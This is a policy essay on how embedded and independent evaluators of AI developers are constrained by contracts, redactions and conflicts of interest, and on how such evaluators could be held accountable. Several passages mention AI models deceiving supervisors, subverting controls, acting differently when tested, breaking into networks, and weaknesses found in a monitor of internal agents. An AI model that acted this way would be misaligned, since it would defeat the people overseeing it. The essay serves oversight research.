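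| What the company can remove | Material in narrow, predefined categories, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Intellectual property and other non-public information, plus all results on internal-only models | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
| What the evaluator can say about the limits | Whether it thinks the redactions are justified | What access OpenAI refused, and whether its restrictions affected the conclusions | How redactions affect the conclusions |

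Neither METR nor Transluce takes payment for this work, though both use computing that the companies supply.

Transluce needs OpenAI's approval for each person it sends, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are sensible grounds for refusing someone, but a company with this power could also turn away a tester known for harsh reports by calling her a security risk. An evaluator could ask the company for written reasons and publish the number of people the company refused.

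The agreements differ most over conversations with employees. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR's team as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. Apollo Research can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer worried about a model would therefore have to let OpenAI know she was talking to the evaluators.

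Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule exists because employees can be wrong or repeat gossip, and a company can't easily disown a statement it has confirmed. But OpenAI can keep an accurate account out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo could then say only that OpenAI had declined and how that limited its conclusions.

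If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first raises the issue with its contact at the company, then with senior executives and the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also go directly to the committee. The committee receives the unredacted report, so managers who want to launch a model can't hide a bad result from it. But the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance, so it can't act as an outside arbitrator.

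OpenAI's agreements with METR and Goodfire cover different work. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. METR sets its own priorities within that run. Picking the largest run at least makes it harder for OpenAI to offer an unusually well-behaved example. OpenAI and METR have agreed only preliminarily to a second assessment, which would cover the systems that monitor OpenAI's models.

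Goodfire analyses what happens inside a model as it works. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, and that seems right. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an evaluator's owners still have a reason to stay on good terms with a developer that may want to buy the firm.

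### The bar on internal-only models

The most damaging clause in these agreements stops Transluce from publishing results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will have access to at least one such model. Outsiders can already buy access to released models, although without the raw reasoning, so the clause hides much of what embedding was supposed to reveal.

It could also make an honest report misleading. Suppose Transluce finds that an internal model deceives its supervisors in 10% of tests and the released model does so in 1%, but it can publish only the second figure. The report would be true, but readers would feel safer than Transluce's researchers did because they wouldn't know the first figure.

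Keeping an unfinished product secret from competitors is a fair reason to delay publishing an evaluation, but not to withhold it permanently, especially when companies already use unfinished models to write code and do research. The contract could let the evaluator publish its results when the company releases the model or after six months, whichever comes first. The board committee would see them in the meantime, as it will under Transluce's agreement.

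### OpenAI's promise and its pilot

AI safety researchers told NPR that the pilot fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, which might show what staff say to one another when no evaluator is present. Transluce also says that its own access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

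OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside evaluators, said the company was giving them deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

This is a reasonable defence of the pilot, which OpenAI had no legal duty to run. It is a weaker answer about the promise, because Altman didn't say that employee-like access would depend on a pilot going well. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes a statement of principles for outside assessors that Ahmad had written in September. Under those principles, OpenAI would get time to fix problems before publication and could ask for redactions. Anyone who compared them with Altman's pledge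 could have seen that the company's detailed plans were more cautious.

Between Altman's pledge and the pilot, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety. They later said they were worried that the company was retreating from embedded evaluation. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the two outside evaluators that investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. When OpenAI announced the pilot, he called the pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to quietly abandon.

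NPR's report contains no evidence that OpenAI fired the three for helping evaluators, and people who have lost their jobs may judge their former employer harshly. But an embedded evaluator needs employees to answer its questions frankly, and a company that can't dismiss Wexcombe's director can still dismiss the engineer who explained the logs to her. The contract should therefore forbid retaliation against employees for what they tell the evaluator, and should require the company to say promptly when it removes someone who was helping the evaluator.

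### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The first major report from an embedded team, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared on 5 November and examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company for eleven weeks from 12 August. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and use of AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the team's access to internal systems and unreleased models had some limits.

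METR concluded that, on tasks with clear answers, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The main evidence was that an index combining many test scores had been rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration and stressed how uncertain this was.

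The team could also compare Anthropic's public and private accounts. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. Its private report gave a central estimate only slightly below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

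Both versions are literally consistent with "less than two", but "roughly two" would have told readers more, as METR suggested. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But it thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An evaluator working only from the public report would have had little basis for saying so.

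Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making its models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny describes the redacted material as key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

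### Reading a redacted report

METR could publish its main conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had used its redaction right, and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. Such disclosures help readers decide which reports to treat with caution. If companies removed the key evidence from 20 of every 100 reports and evaluators couldn't mention the redactions, readers would have to assume that any report had a one-in-five chance of lacking its key evidence. With disclosure, readers would know which 20 were affected and need not worry about the other 80.

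METR's report belongs with the 20. Readers can still learn that a competent team saw the private data and thinks the acceleration is about twofold. The benchmark analysis gives this estimate some support, although its range is wide. Otherwise, readers have to rely on METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal.

The hidden evidence does not necessarily point the other way. METR says Anthropic wanted to prevent confidential details from helping rival developers move faster, and that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. If all of it had been published, outside experts might have disagreed just as much, but they could have said what they disagreed about.

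Anthropic's own interests don't settle the matter either, because it isn't clear which answer the company would have preferred. In the earlier examples, a warning stayed credible because everyone was pressing for reassurance. Here, a finding of faster progress is in tension with the company's public statement in August and may invite regulation, but it also supports Amodei's call for the industry to slow down and suggests to investors that Anthropic is ahead of its rivals.

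Anthropic's reason is hard to dismiss, because details of how a company speeds up its research could help others do the same, which would worsen the danger METR was studying. But almost any good evidence of why research is getting faster also hints at how to make it faster, so the exception covers nearly everything on this subject. A redaction clause that leaves most of a cybersecurity report intact could remove the core of a report on research speed, so the parties should test the wording against the planned subject before they sign.

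The terms announced in October may be narrower than those that applied to METR's report. Сизов quotes Anthropic as saying that it can require redactions only in narrow, predefined categories, whereas according to METR's report the company has rights over "any non-public information". METR began work two months before the announcement, so the older terms probably applied. Its next report should show whether the new terms make much difference.

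Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask for the missing evidence. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied a week later. She broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but refused to give the committee the unredacted report. She accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

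Anthropic could have let two staff members of the UK AI Security Institute read the full report and publish one page on whether METR's conclusions followed from the evidence. This would have been a middle option between publishing the report and refusing to. Anthropic already works with the institute, whose staff handle secret material. Competitors would have learned almost nothing from the page, and readers would have had a second opinion from people whom Anthropic had not admitted as embedded evaluators.

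The dropped computing check is a different problem, because a second reader can't review a test that never took place. Readers know about it only because METR disclosed it. Without the check, METR hasn't confirmed anything about how Anthropic spends its computing power, though this doesn't show that the company neglects safety. A contract could fix the list of planned checks at the start and require the company to publish a reason for withdrawing any of them.

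### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the way regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. In both cases, outsiders work in the building, read internal documents and get to know the staff, but their legal positions are very different.

American law entitles federal examiners to see all of a bank's affairs and to question its officers under oath. Obstructing them can be a crime. Their agencies can order a bank to change its practices, fine it and remove its executives, and a bank can't dismiss examiners it dislikes. METR has none of these powers, but it can publish its conclusions, while bank examiners must keep almost everything they find secret, including the ratings they give. Bank examiners' agencies can enforce a finding that the public never hears of, whereas METR's findings have an effect only if someone reads them and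 acts.

The New York Federal Reserve's supervisors grew too close to the banks they supervised, despite having legal powers over them. After the 2008 financial crisis, the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to investigate what the supervisors had missed. Beim's 2009 report described supervisors who deferred too much to the banks, feared contradicting their bosses, and weakened their findings by seeking too much internal agreement. One employee said they saw capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

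Beim relied on interviews held after a disaster, when people tend to look for someone to blame, so his report can't show how common the problem was. A later case suggests that the problem persisted, or at least that some staff thought so. In 2012 the New York Fed fired Carmen Segarra, an examiner it had assigned to Goldman Sachs, after seven months. She claimed that her superiors had pressed her to soften a finding about the bank's policy on conflicts of interest, and she released secret recordings of their meetings. The New York Fed denied firing her over the finding, and the courts dismissed her lawsuit without a trial.

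The evidence is better on how much the choice of supervisor matters. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi studied American banks that federal and state supervisors took turns examining. The schedule was set in advance, so the banks couldn't choose the gentler supervisor, and both groups used the same rating scale. Federal supervisors lowered ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors, who then partly reversed the downgrades by raising ratings more often. More banks failed where state supervisors were more lenient relative to federal ones.

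Agarwal and his co-authors' evidence pointed to state supervisors being more lenient because they paid more attention to the local economy and, to some extent, had fewer resources. A rule against job moves would not have fixed either cause, and the study found no support for the idea that supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. It covers periodic examinations of mostly smaller banks, so it can't show whether working among bankers every day makes an examiner lenient.

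AI evaluators could borrow the bank supervisors' practice of alternating. If Wexcombe and another evaluator took turns at Orrin every six months, each would have reported only three times after three years, too few to tell leniency from chance. If they did the same at ten developers, each would have reported thirty times, and a consistent gap between their results would be hard to attribute to chance. The gap wouldn't prove which evaluator was right, but it would give readers a reason to ask. The two evaluators would need to use a common scale, as the bank supervisors did, and AI evaluation doesn't have one yet.

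### Shares, jobs and friendships

When a company redacts the evidence, readers have to rely mostly on the people who saw it, so it matters more who those people are and what they stand to gain.

Shares are the easiest conflict of interest to measure. Suppose a Wexcombe tester used to work at Orrin and still owns $400,000 of its shares. If her report lowers their value by 5%, she loses $20,000. Under Anthropic's criteria, independent evaluators cannot hold equity in the company they evaluate. Wexcombe should also apply this rule to its testers' partners and to any right to receive shares later, because people who leave AI companies often keep some.

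Job moves are harder to regulate. During METR's assessment of Anthropic, one team member disclosed that they had discussed a role with the company and declined its offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR was right to tell readers, but a stricter rule would remove anyone from an assessment as soon as they started such talks.

A cooling-off period makes people wait before moving from an evaluator to a company they have evaluated. American bank examiners who have led the supervision of a bank must wait a year before working for it. OpenAI's protocols for its embedded evaluators also include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A long wait would further reduce the temptation to go easy on a possible future employer, but qualified testers are scarce and the companies pay far better. If Wexcombe demanded three years, some of the best candidates would go straight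 to Orrin. Wexcombe could probably enforce a wait of about one year at most for everyone who worked on an Orrin report, with pay for anyone who can't find other work.

Financial accounts don't show friendships between an evaluator's staff and employees of the companies it evaluates. METR has stated that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works in a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some staff from those companies. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), a long attack on METR's independence, bases its most serious charge on this statement. It argues that under the standards that bind accountants, having lived with or dated people at the audited firm would normally count as a conflict of interest, and METR might have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic.

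Gyges also objects that METR has about 35 employees while Anthropic has thousands, and that the free computing METR accepts from AI companies can be worth millions of dollars. Gyges adds that everyone at METR knows Anthropic can end the arrangement when it likes.

The essay also traces METR's funding. Coefficient Giving, a large donor to AI work, funded the organisation from which METR split off. METR later received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Coefficient Giving's main funders are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president.

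The objection about revocable access is right, and METR partly concedes it. The objection about size holds for policing a whole company, but a small team can still answer one narrow question well, as METR did in November. The funding chain shows that the same few people and donors are connected to both organisations, but not that anyone used the money to influence a report. Gyges admits being unable to prove that RAND's money was always meant for METR. The suggestion that the arrangement looks like an attempt to sabotage oversight goes well beyond this evidence.

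METR's record is also evidence that it doesn't simply protect its friends. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised a staff survey in the report for flaws including its small sample and the framing of its questions. Anthropic then gave METR more access. But a company can tolerate criticism of its reasoning, and nobody yet knows what would happen to METR's access if METR found something that ought to stop a profitable release.

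Evaluators have begun to write common rules. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, and Transluce has promised to use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. If every evaluator reported its terms in the same form, readers could easily see when one had accepted a clause that others had refused. But the standard can't make a company agree to better terms. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, work under standard terms and observe cooling-off periods. Of these, standard terms would do the most to reduce a company's leverage over evaluators, because Orrin couldn't offer more access to whichever evaluator asked for the weakest publication rights.

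Disclosure and cooling-off periods do little about friendships. Wexcombe can't sensibly publish a list of its testers' friends, and the field is so small that excluding everyone who knew someone at Orrin would leave nobody to do the testing. It could instead keep anyone with a partner, former partner, housemate or close relative at Orrin off the team, and publish how many people it had excluded. It could also rent its own office, which would cost little compared with testing a model and would stop its staff from having lunch every day with the people they assess.

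### Why evaluators still want to be inside

An evaluator might prefer to avoid these compromises by staying outside the company, testing what it can buy and publishing everything, but it couldn't answer some questions that way. Transluce intends to continue doing fully public research, and says that embedded assessments can't replace other forms of oversight.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo will examine whether training rewards models for trying to subvert the controls on them, whether tests can bring out this behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. An outsider with paid access can only attempt to bring out the behaviour in tests. Even that is getting harder, because models' awareness of being tested affects how they behave, as Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI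 found. Records of what a model did during ordinary work avoid much of this problem, but only the company has them.

Inside access has already produced findings of this kind. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks at OpenAI and found weaknesses in the system that monitors its internal AI agents, as it stood in July. Customers never see that system, so they could not have found the weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this.

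Gyges would reply that a weak insider can be worse than none, because the company can say that independent experts are watching. That is a real danger if readers learn only that evaluators are embedded in the company, and not on what terms. The danger would be much smaller if the evaluator stated on the first page of every report what it had asked to see and what the company had refused.

Wexcombe could avoid some of the trade-off by using two separate teams at Orrin. The outside team would test the model on the practice hospital network with ordinary access and publish all twenty trials. The inside team would read the training records and the logs of Orrin's own use, and accept that some of its evidence would stay secret. Each team would write its report before seeing the other's results. If the inside team reported that the model was harmless but the outside team saw it break in seven times,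 the hospital manager would know which report to question, and Orrin could not use redactions to hide the disagreement.

The inside team also needs Orrin to give up its power to end the arrangement when convenient. Orrin could agree to keep access open until Wexcombe publishes, and to give six months' notice and public reasons before ending the arrangement. If Orrin refuses, as it may well do, Wexcombe can still send in the outside team and say in its report which clause Orrin would not sign.

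## Holding an independent evaluator to account

Wexcombe's director has a single seven-year term, needs nobody's permission to publish, and is safe from lawsuits over findings she made in good faith. These protections help the hospital manager if Wexcombe is right about Orrin's model, but they also make it hard for anyone to do something about it if Wexcombe is careless.

### The democratic objection

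The objection to independent evaluators is that they have power over other people without having to answer for how they use it. It rests on three claims: evaluators make choices that depend on values; nobody elected them, and voters can't remove them; and the rules that stop a minister from punishing an honest finding also stop her from punishing an incompetent one.

Wexcombe makes value judgments, even though the minister decides whether Orrin may release its model. Its testers spent their time on hospital networks, which left less for benefit fraud. They gave the model a few hours for each attempt instead of a few days, which probably lowered the number of break-ins. Parliament can settle the largest questions beforehand, such as what level of danger requires permission, but it can't write every test plan.

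Wexcombe's director is also unelected, as judges are in most countries. How much this matters depends on how much power she has. An evaluator that can only publish its findings needs less accountability than one that can block a release, though a false alarm could still cost Orrin a lot of money. The objection is stronger against private evaluators, because voters have no say over METR's board, whereas an elected parliament wrote Wexcombe's statute and can repeal it. METR can reply that nobody has to give it access or believe its findings, but an evaluator loses that defence once a law makes its audits compulsory.

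The claim about incompetence is the hardest to answer. Accountability as Bovens defines it partly answers it, because it comes after the act and so doesn't require anyone to approve a finding in advance. Parliament can also base the consequences on how Wexcombe did the work. It could punish the director for skipping trials, losing data or hiding a conflict of interest, but not for a result that later turns out to be wrong. If the true break-in rate of Orrin's model were only 20%, an honest test of twenty trials would still produce seven or more break-ins about 9% of the time.

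### Tucker's conditions for delegating power

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, tried to work out when a democracy may give power to people it can't vote out. His book *Unelected Power* (2018) sets seven conditions, which Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints. They concern bodies that decide policy, but they are a useful check on Wexcombe too:

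| Tucker's condition | Does Wexcombe meet it? |
|---|---|
| Legislators can specify the goal | Mostly, if parliament lists the dangers and sets the levels |
| Society's preferences are fairly stable and concern a major social cost | The cost could be major, but opinions about AI are still changing |
| Government has trouble committing itself to a settled policy | Yes, because sponsors gain by breaking a promise to publish once the result is bad |
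| The body's tools should work, and outside experts can judge them | Only partly, because the tests are new and many of the experts work for developers |
| The body makes no big choices about values or who gains and loses | Yes if it only reports findings, no if it decides on releases |
| The legislature can oversee the body | Doubtful, because few legislators have staff who can read a test log |
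| Society can give the body's leaders enough prestige to keep them loyal to the goal | Probably, though AI companies can offer far more money |

Tucker rejects the most common argument for independent agencies, that the subject needs experts. In The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, he points out that experts could publish their advice and leave the decision to politicians. He thinks the best reason to protect experts who make decisions is the need for a credible commitment.

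Wexcombe already publishes its findings and leaves decisions to the minister. But David Nutt also only gave advice, and he still lost his post. A government can break a promise to let experts publish just as it can break a promise to keep inflation low. Tucker's argument about commitment therefore supports protecting advisers as well, although their protection needs less justification because they have less power.

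Tucker presents his conditions as both necessary and sufficient. Van 't Klooster (2020), in a review also titled *Unelected Power*, counts between 17 and more than 40 requirements once he includes Tucker's rules for designing an agency, and finds it implausible that missing one of them would make an agency illegitimate. He thinks they work better as conditions sufficient to answer the usual objections. Money and Banking treats them much this way in practice, finding that the Federal Reserve falls short on several conditions but still considering the case for its independence compelling.

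Van 't Klooster also doubts that any central bank can avoid choices about who gains and loses. He cites the Bank of England's estimate that its bond purchases after the financial crisis raised household wealth by about £3,000 for the poorest tenth of households and by an average of £350,000 for the wealthiest. The Bank was trying to raise inflation and did not set out to enrich anyone. Similarly, an evaluator that tests a model's safeguards only in English gives less protection to people who speak other languages, whatever it intends. Wexcombe can't avoid such effects, but it can publish a list of what it chose to leave out, and parliament can then tell it to add something.

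Based on the table, Parliament could also hire a few technical staff for the committee that questions Wexcombe, and pay universities to check Wexcombe's methods.

### Independent bodies that did poor work

Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) ended nearly all early access to its figures in 2017, and there is no sign that ministers manipulated them afterwards. Its unemployment figures still became unreliable, because the share of households responding to the underlying survey fell from about half to 17% within a decade. The ONS suspended the figures in October 2023 because the sample was too small, and brought them back the following February with a warning about their quality.

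The UK Statistics Authority and the Cabinet Office asked Sir Robert Devereux, a former senior civil servant, to examine the Office for National Statistics (ONS) after problems with several core economic statistics. According to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Systemic Review of Economic Statistics produced by ONS*, his report, *Independent Review by Sir Robert Devereux KCB, June 2025*, attributed most of the problems to the ONS's own performance. Managers had taken a commendable interest in new methods and in topics of political debate, and the less exciting core statistics had lost priority. People in many countries have also become less willing to answer surveys, but this explains only part of the problems.

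The *Devereux Review of the Office for National Statistics performance and culture* called past fixes too piecemeal and asked for a sustained effort on core statistics. The staff union Prospect (2025) highlighted Devereux's finding of a "reluctance, at senior levels, to hear and act on difficult news". A statistics office can therefore be free to tell ministers bad news even when its own managers don't want to hear it.

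The same could easily happen at Wexcombe. Inventing a test for some strange new behaviour is more interesting than running the hospital test on every new model, and it gets more attention. If Wexcombe's freedom to choose its methods also lets it neglect routine work, the hospital manager may find that Wexcombe's latest report on break-ins is a year old. Parliament could require a minimum number of routine tests each year and still let Wexcombe decide how to run them.

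Devereux also wanted to split the top job at the ONS between a chief statistician and a manager of the organisation. Dunton (2025), in *Devereux review highlights ‘deep seated issues’ at ONS*, reports that the Authority's chair and the Cabinet Office's top official accepted this. The change should give the statistician more time for statistics. But whoever chooses the manager gains influence over staff and money, so a government could use the manager to weaken a statistical series it found inconvenient.

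Evaluators also hold confidential information that belongs to others. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models, and later systematically probed METR's internet-facing systems. METR believes nobody accessed sensitive information in either case.

These seem to have been minor incidents, and METR deserves credit for disclosing them. But an evaluator that works with several AI companies is an attractive target, and its independence doesn't protect its computers. A serious leak would harm the companies and give them a good reason to restrict every evaluator's access. Someone should therefore inspect evaluators' security, but if developers did it, they could fail the evaluators they disliked. Kalkar and colleagues would give the job to the body that licenses evaluators, or to a trusted third party.

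### Who checks the evaluator, and what pressure returns

Bovens gives three reasons for wanting accountability. It lets elected representatives control the people they have delegated power to, it prevents any one body from becoming too powerful, and it makes public bodies learn from their mistakes. Every method of holding an evaluator to account also gives someone a new way to pressure it.

A legislative hearing is the most direct way to hold an independent evaluator to account. Days after the Devereux review, a committee of MPs questioned Emma Rourke, the acting national statistician. Dunton (2025), in *Interim ONS perm sec acknowledges culture failings*, reports that she said the ONS was having to rebuild its ability to listen to staff concerns, which was a useful admission to have on the record. The committee's chair also described her predecessor as "like a hybrid of a Medici prince and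 Blofeld", the James Bond villain, a memorable remark that offered no help with fixing surveys.

Hearings expose Wexcombe to party politics again. A member with an Orrin office in her district could use them to try to discredit the seven break-ins, and a committee that also controls Wexcombe's budget could threaten it without saying so. Wexcombe should have to answer any question about a finished report and hand over the test logs, in private if releasing them publicly would be dangerous. The committee should not see drafts or discuss tests still running.

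Outside reviews can go deeper. After British inflation reached 11% in 2022, far above the Bank of England's forecasts, the Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to examine its forecasting. His April 2024 review found that the Bank's forecasts had become much less accurate, but that other central banks and forecasters had done about as badly. It also found that outdated software and a flawed central model were making the staff's work harder. He made 12 recommendations, and the Bank promised to act on all of them.

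The Bank had chosen its own reviewer, a fellow central banker. He had the expertise to find the software problems, but a critic of central banking might have asked other questions. When the government chooses the reviewer, as it partly did with Devereux, it can time the review to punish a finding. If Wexcombe's minister announced an inquiry into its performance the week after the Orrin report, nobody could prove the motive. A statute could avoid both problems by requiring a review every three years and letting the parliamentary committee choose the reviewer. The reviewer would examine a random sample of past reports, so that neither Wexcombe nor the minister could choose which ones were reviewed.

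Repeat testing by a second evaluator catches errors that a reviewer reading files would miss. But it matters a great deal who can ask for a repeat. In the earlier example with 1,000 models, an honest evaluator issued 170 warnings, 80 of them right, and missed 20 unsafe models. Suppose developers appeal against every warning, and it stands only if a second, equally accurate evaluator independently agrees:

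| | No appeals | Developers can appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that stand | 170 | 73 |
| Share of those warnings that are right | 47% | 88% |
| Unsafe models that end up with a clean report | 20 | 36 |
| Risk after a clean report | 2.4% | 3.9% |

The appeals remove 81 false alarms, which benefits the developers affected, but they also clear 16 unsafe models. Nobody appeals a false clean report, because the hospitals it endangers don't know it is wrong. Both evaluators in this example are honest, so a one-sided right of appeal makes clean reports less reliable even without corruption. A fairer system would publish both results, retest a random share of the models that received clean reports, and let hospitals and insurers request a second test.

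Kalkar and colleagues propose sending disputes about a finding to a panel of other licensed evaluators who had no part in the original work. Because panel members may compete with the first evaluator for contracts or be friends with its staff, they should publish their reasons and leave the original finding on the record even if they overturn it.

Lawsuits can punish carelessness, but they favour whoever can afford them. Suppose there is a 5% chance that Orrin sues over any warning, and defending a case costs $2 million. Each warning costs the evaluator $100,000 on average, while a clean report costs it nothing unless hospitals also sue. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft that members of Congress released in June 2026, would address this by making licensed verifiers immune from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct.

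That rule would protect an evaluator from Orrin. It might also protect one that ran three trials and guessed the results of the rest, because it is hard to prove that carelessness was wilful misconduct. A better rule would bar developers from suing over a finding made in good faith, but would let people who came to harm after relying on a clean report sue a private evaluator for gross negligence, up to a limit that the evaluator could insure.

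Financial auditing relies heavily on inspection. The US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom. It inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors read the files from some of a firm's past audits to see whether the evidence supported the auditor's opinion. The evidence was insufficient in 46% of the audits they examined in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Inspectors pick many audits because they look risky, so the share among all audits is probably lower. A failed inspection also doesn't mean the audited company's accounts were wrong.

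Public companies and stockbroking firms fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects auditors, through a compulsory fee that they can't withhold after a harsh inspection. The PCAOB's leaders are less protected than its income. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves the PCAOB's budget and appoints its board. The SEC removed one PCAOB chair in 2021, after a change of president, and the SEC's chairman asked another to resign in 2025, after the next change.

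Audit firms have also undermined the inspections meant to check their work. KPMG, one of the largest firms, hired PCAOB staff and obtained confidential lists of the KPMG audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG staff then altered the files of audits they had already finished. The SEC fined the firm $50 million in 2019.

For AI, Kalkar and colleagues suggest that inspectors examine a mix of cases, some chosen at random and others because they are high-stakes or have drawn credible complaints. An evaluator whose conclusions were unsupported would have to redo the work at its own expense, and serious or repeated failures would bar it from new assignments. They also suggest hiding test cases in routine work, as forensic laboratories do. An inspector could train a model with a hidden flaw and send it to Wexcombe as an ordinary job. KPMG's tactic would not help Wexcombe much here unless someone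 told it which model was the test.

### The published override

A government sometimes has a good reason to overrule an independent body. New Zealand and Britain wrote laws that let ministers overrule the central bank, but only publicly.

New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act 1989 made stable prices the bank's main aim. The government could order the bank to pursue a different economic aim for up to 12 months at a time, but it had to publish the formal order and present it to parliament. A finance minister who wanted cheap loans before an election could not just ask the governor privately. She would have to announce that she was suspending the goal of stable prices, and anyone negotiating wages could respond at once.

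The Bank of England Act 1998 is stricter. The Treasury can issue an order directing the Bank on monetary policy only if the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require it, and only after consulting the governor. It must put the order before Parliament. The order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses approve it, and after three months in any case.

Tucker generalises from such laws in principles reprinted by Money and Banking. He argues that any power to override an independent agency should be explicit in statute, and that a government that uses it should tell the legislature and the public. He also rules out suspending an agency's independence in an emergency without a formal legal measure.

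An override for an AI evaluator has to work differently. If a government orders a central bank to set interest rates at 3%, then the rate is 3%. It can't order Orrin's model to have broken in fewer times. Under the model mandate the minister can already allow the release despite the finding, so she has no need to change it. What she might legitimately need is to delay a dangerous publication, put an urgent test first or stop a hazardous one. The following clause limits her to those powers:

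The minister may direct the evaluator to delay all or part of a report that would help someone cause serious harm, to test a named danger before others, or to stop a test that endangers the public. She may not direct it to change a method, a result or the wording of a finding. A direction must be in writing and takes effect when the minister lays it before parliament with her reasons. If publishing some of those reasons would be dangerous, she gives the full reasons to the responsible committee in private and publishes the rest. The evaluator publishes the direction the same day and may add its own view. A direction lapses after 28 days unless parliament renews it, and after three months even if renewed. If the minister asks for any of these things by other means, the request has no effect and the evaluator must publish it.

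Suppose the minister wants to hold back the report on Orrin's model until after the launch. She would have to tell parliament that the report is dangerous, and Wexcombe could reply the same day that publishing the number of break-ins would not help anyone break in. The hospital manager would not know the result, but she would know that the minister had delayed it. If the reports that ministers delay are mostly alarming ones, the manager can treat the delay as a warning and wait before installing the model.

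Neither government is known to have used its power over its central bank. The publicity may have deterred them, or they may have found quieter methods, such as choosing agreeable governors. A government with a large majority could also get parliament to approve an unjustified delay. The clause doesn't prevent this, but legislators would have to vote for the delay under their own names.

### What the AI audit laws require

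Several governments have begun to write rules for private evaluators. Their laws differ most in who may act as an evaluator, and who can stop one from working:

| Law | What "independent" means | Who admits the evaluator | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Neither side has a financial interest in the other, and pay doesn't depend on the result | The developer that hires it | Nobody, though the attorney general can penalise the developer |
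| California SB 813 | The evaluator doesn't depend on the company for its operations or management, and pay doesn't depend on the result | The state's Government Operations Agency | The same agency |
| California AB 1405 | No interest or relationship likely to impair judgement, and no auditing of its own work | The same agency, through a register | The same agency, after notice, but accountants answer to their own board |
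| Connecticut HB 5222 | No definition | The consumer protection department | The department's commissioner |
| US FRONTIER AI Act (proposed) | Largely for the licensing authority to settle | The Commerce Department | Presumably the Commerce Department |
| EU code of practice | No financial, operational or management dependence on the company | The company that hires it | Nobody, though the European Commission can act against the company |

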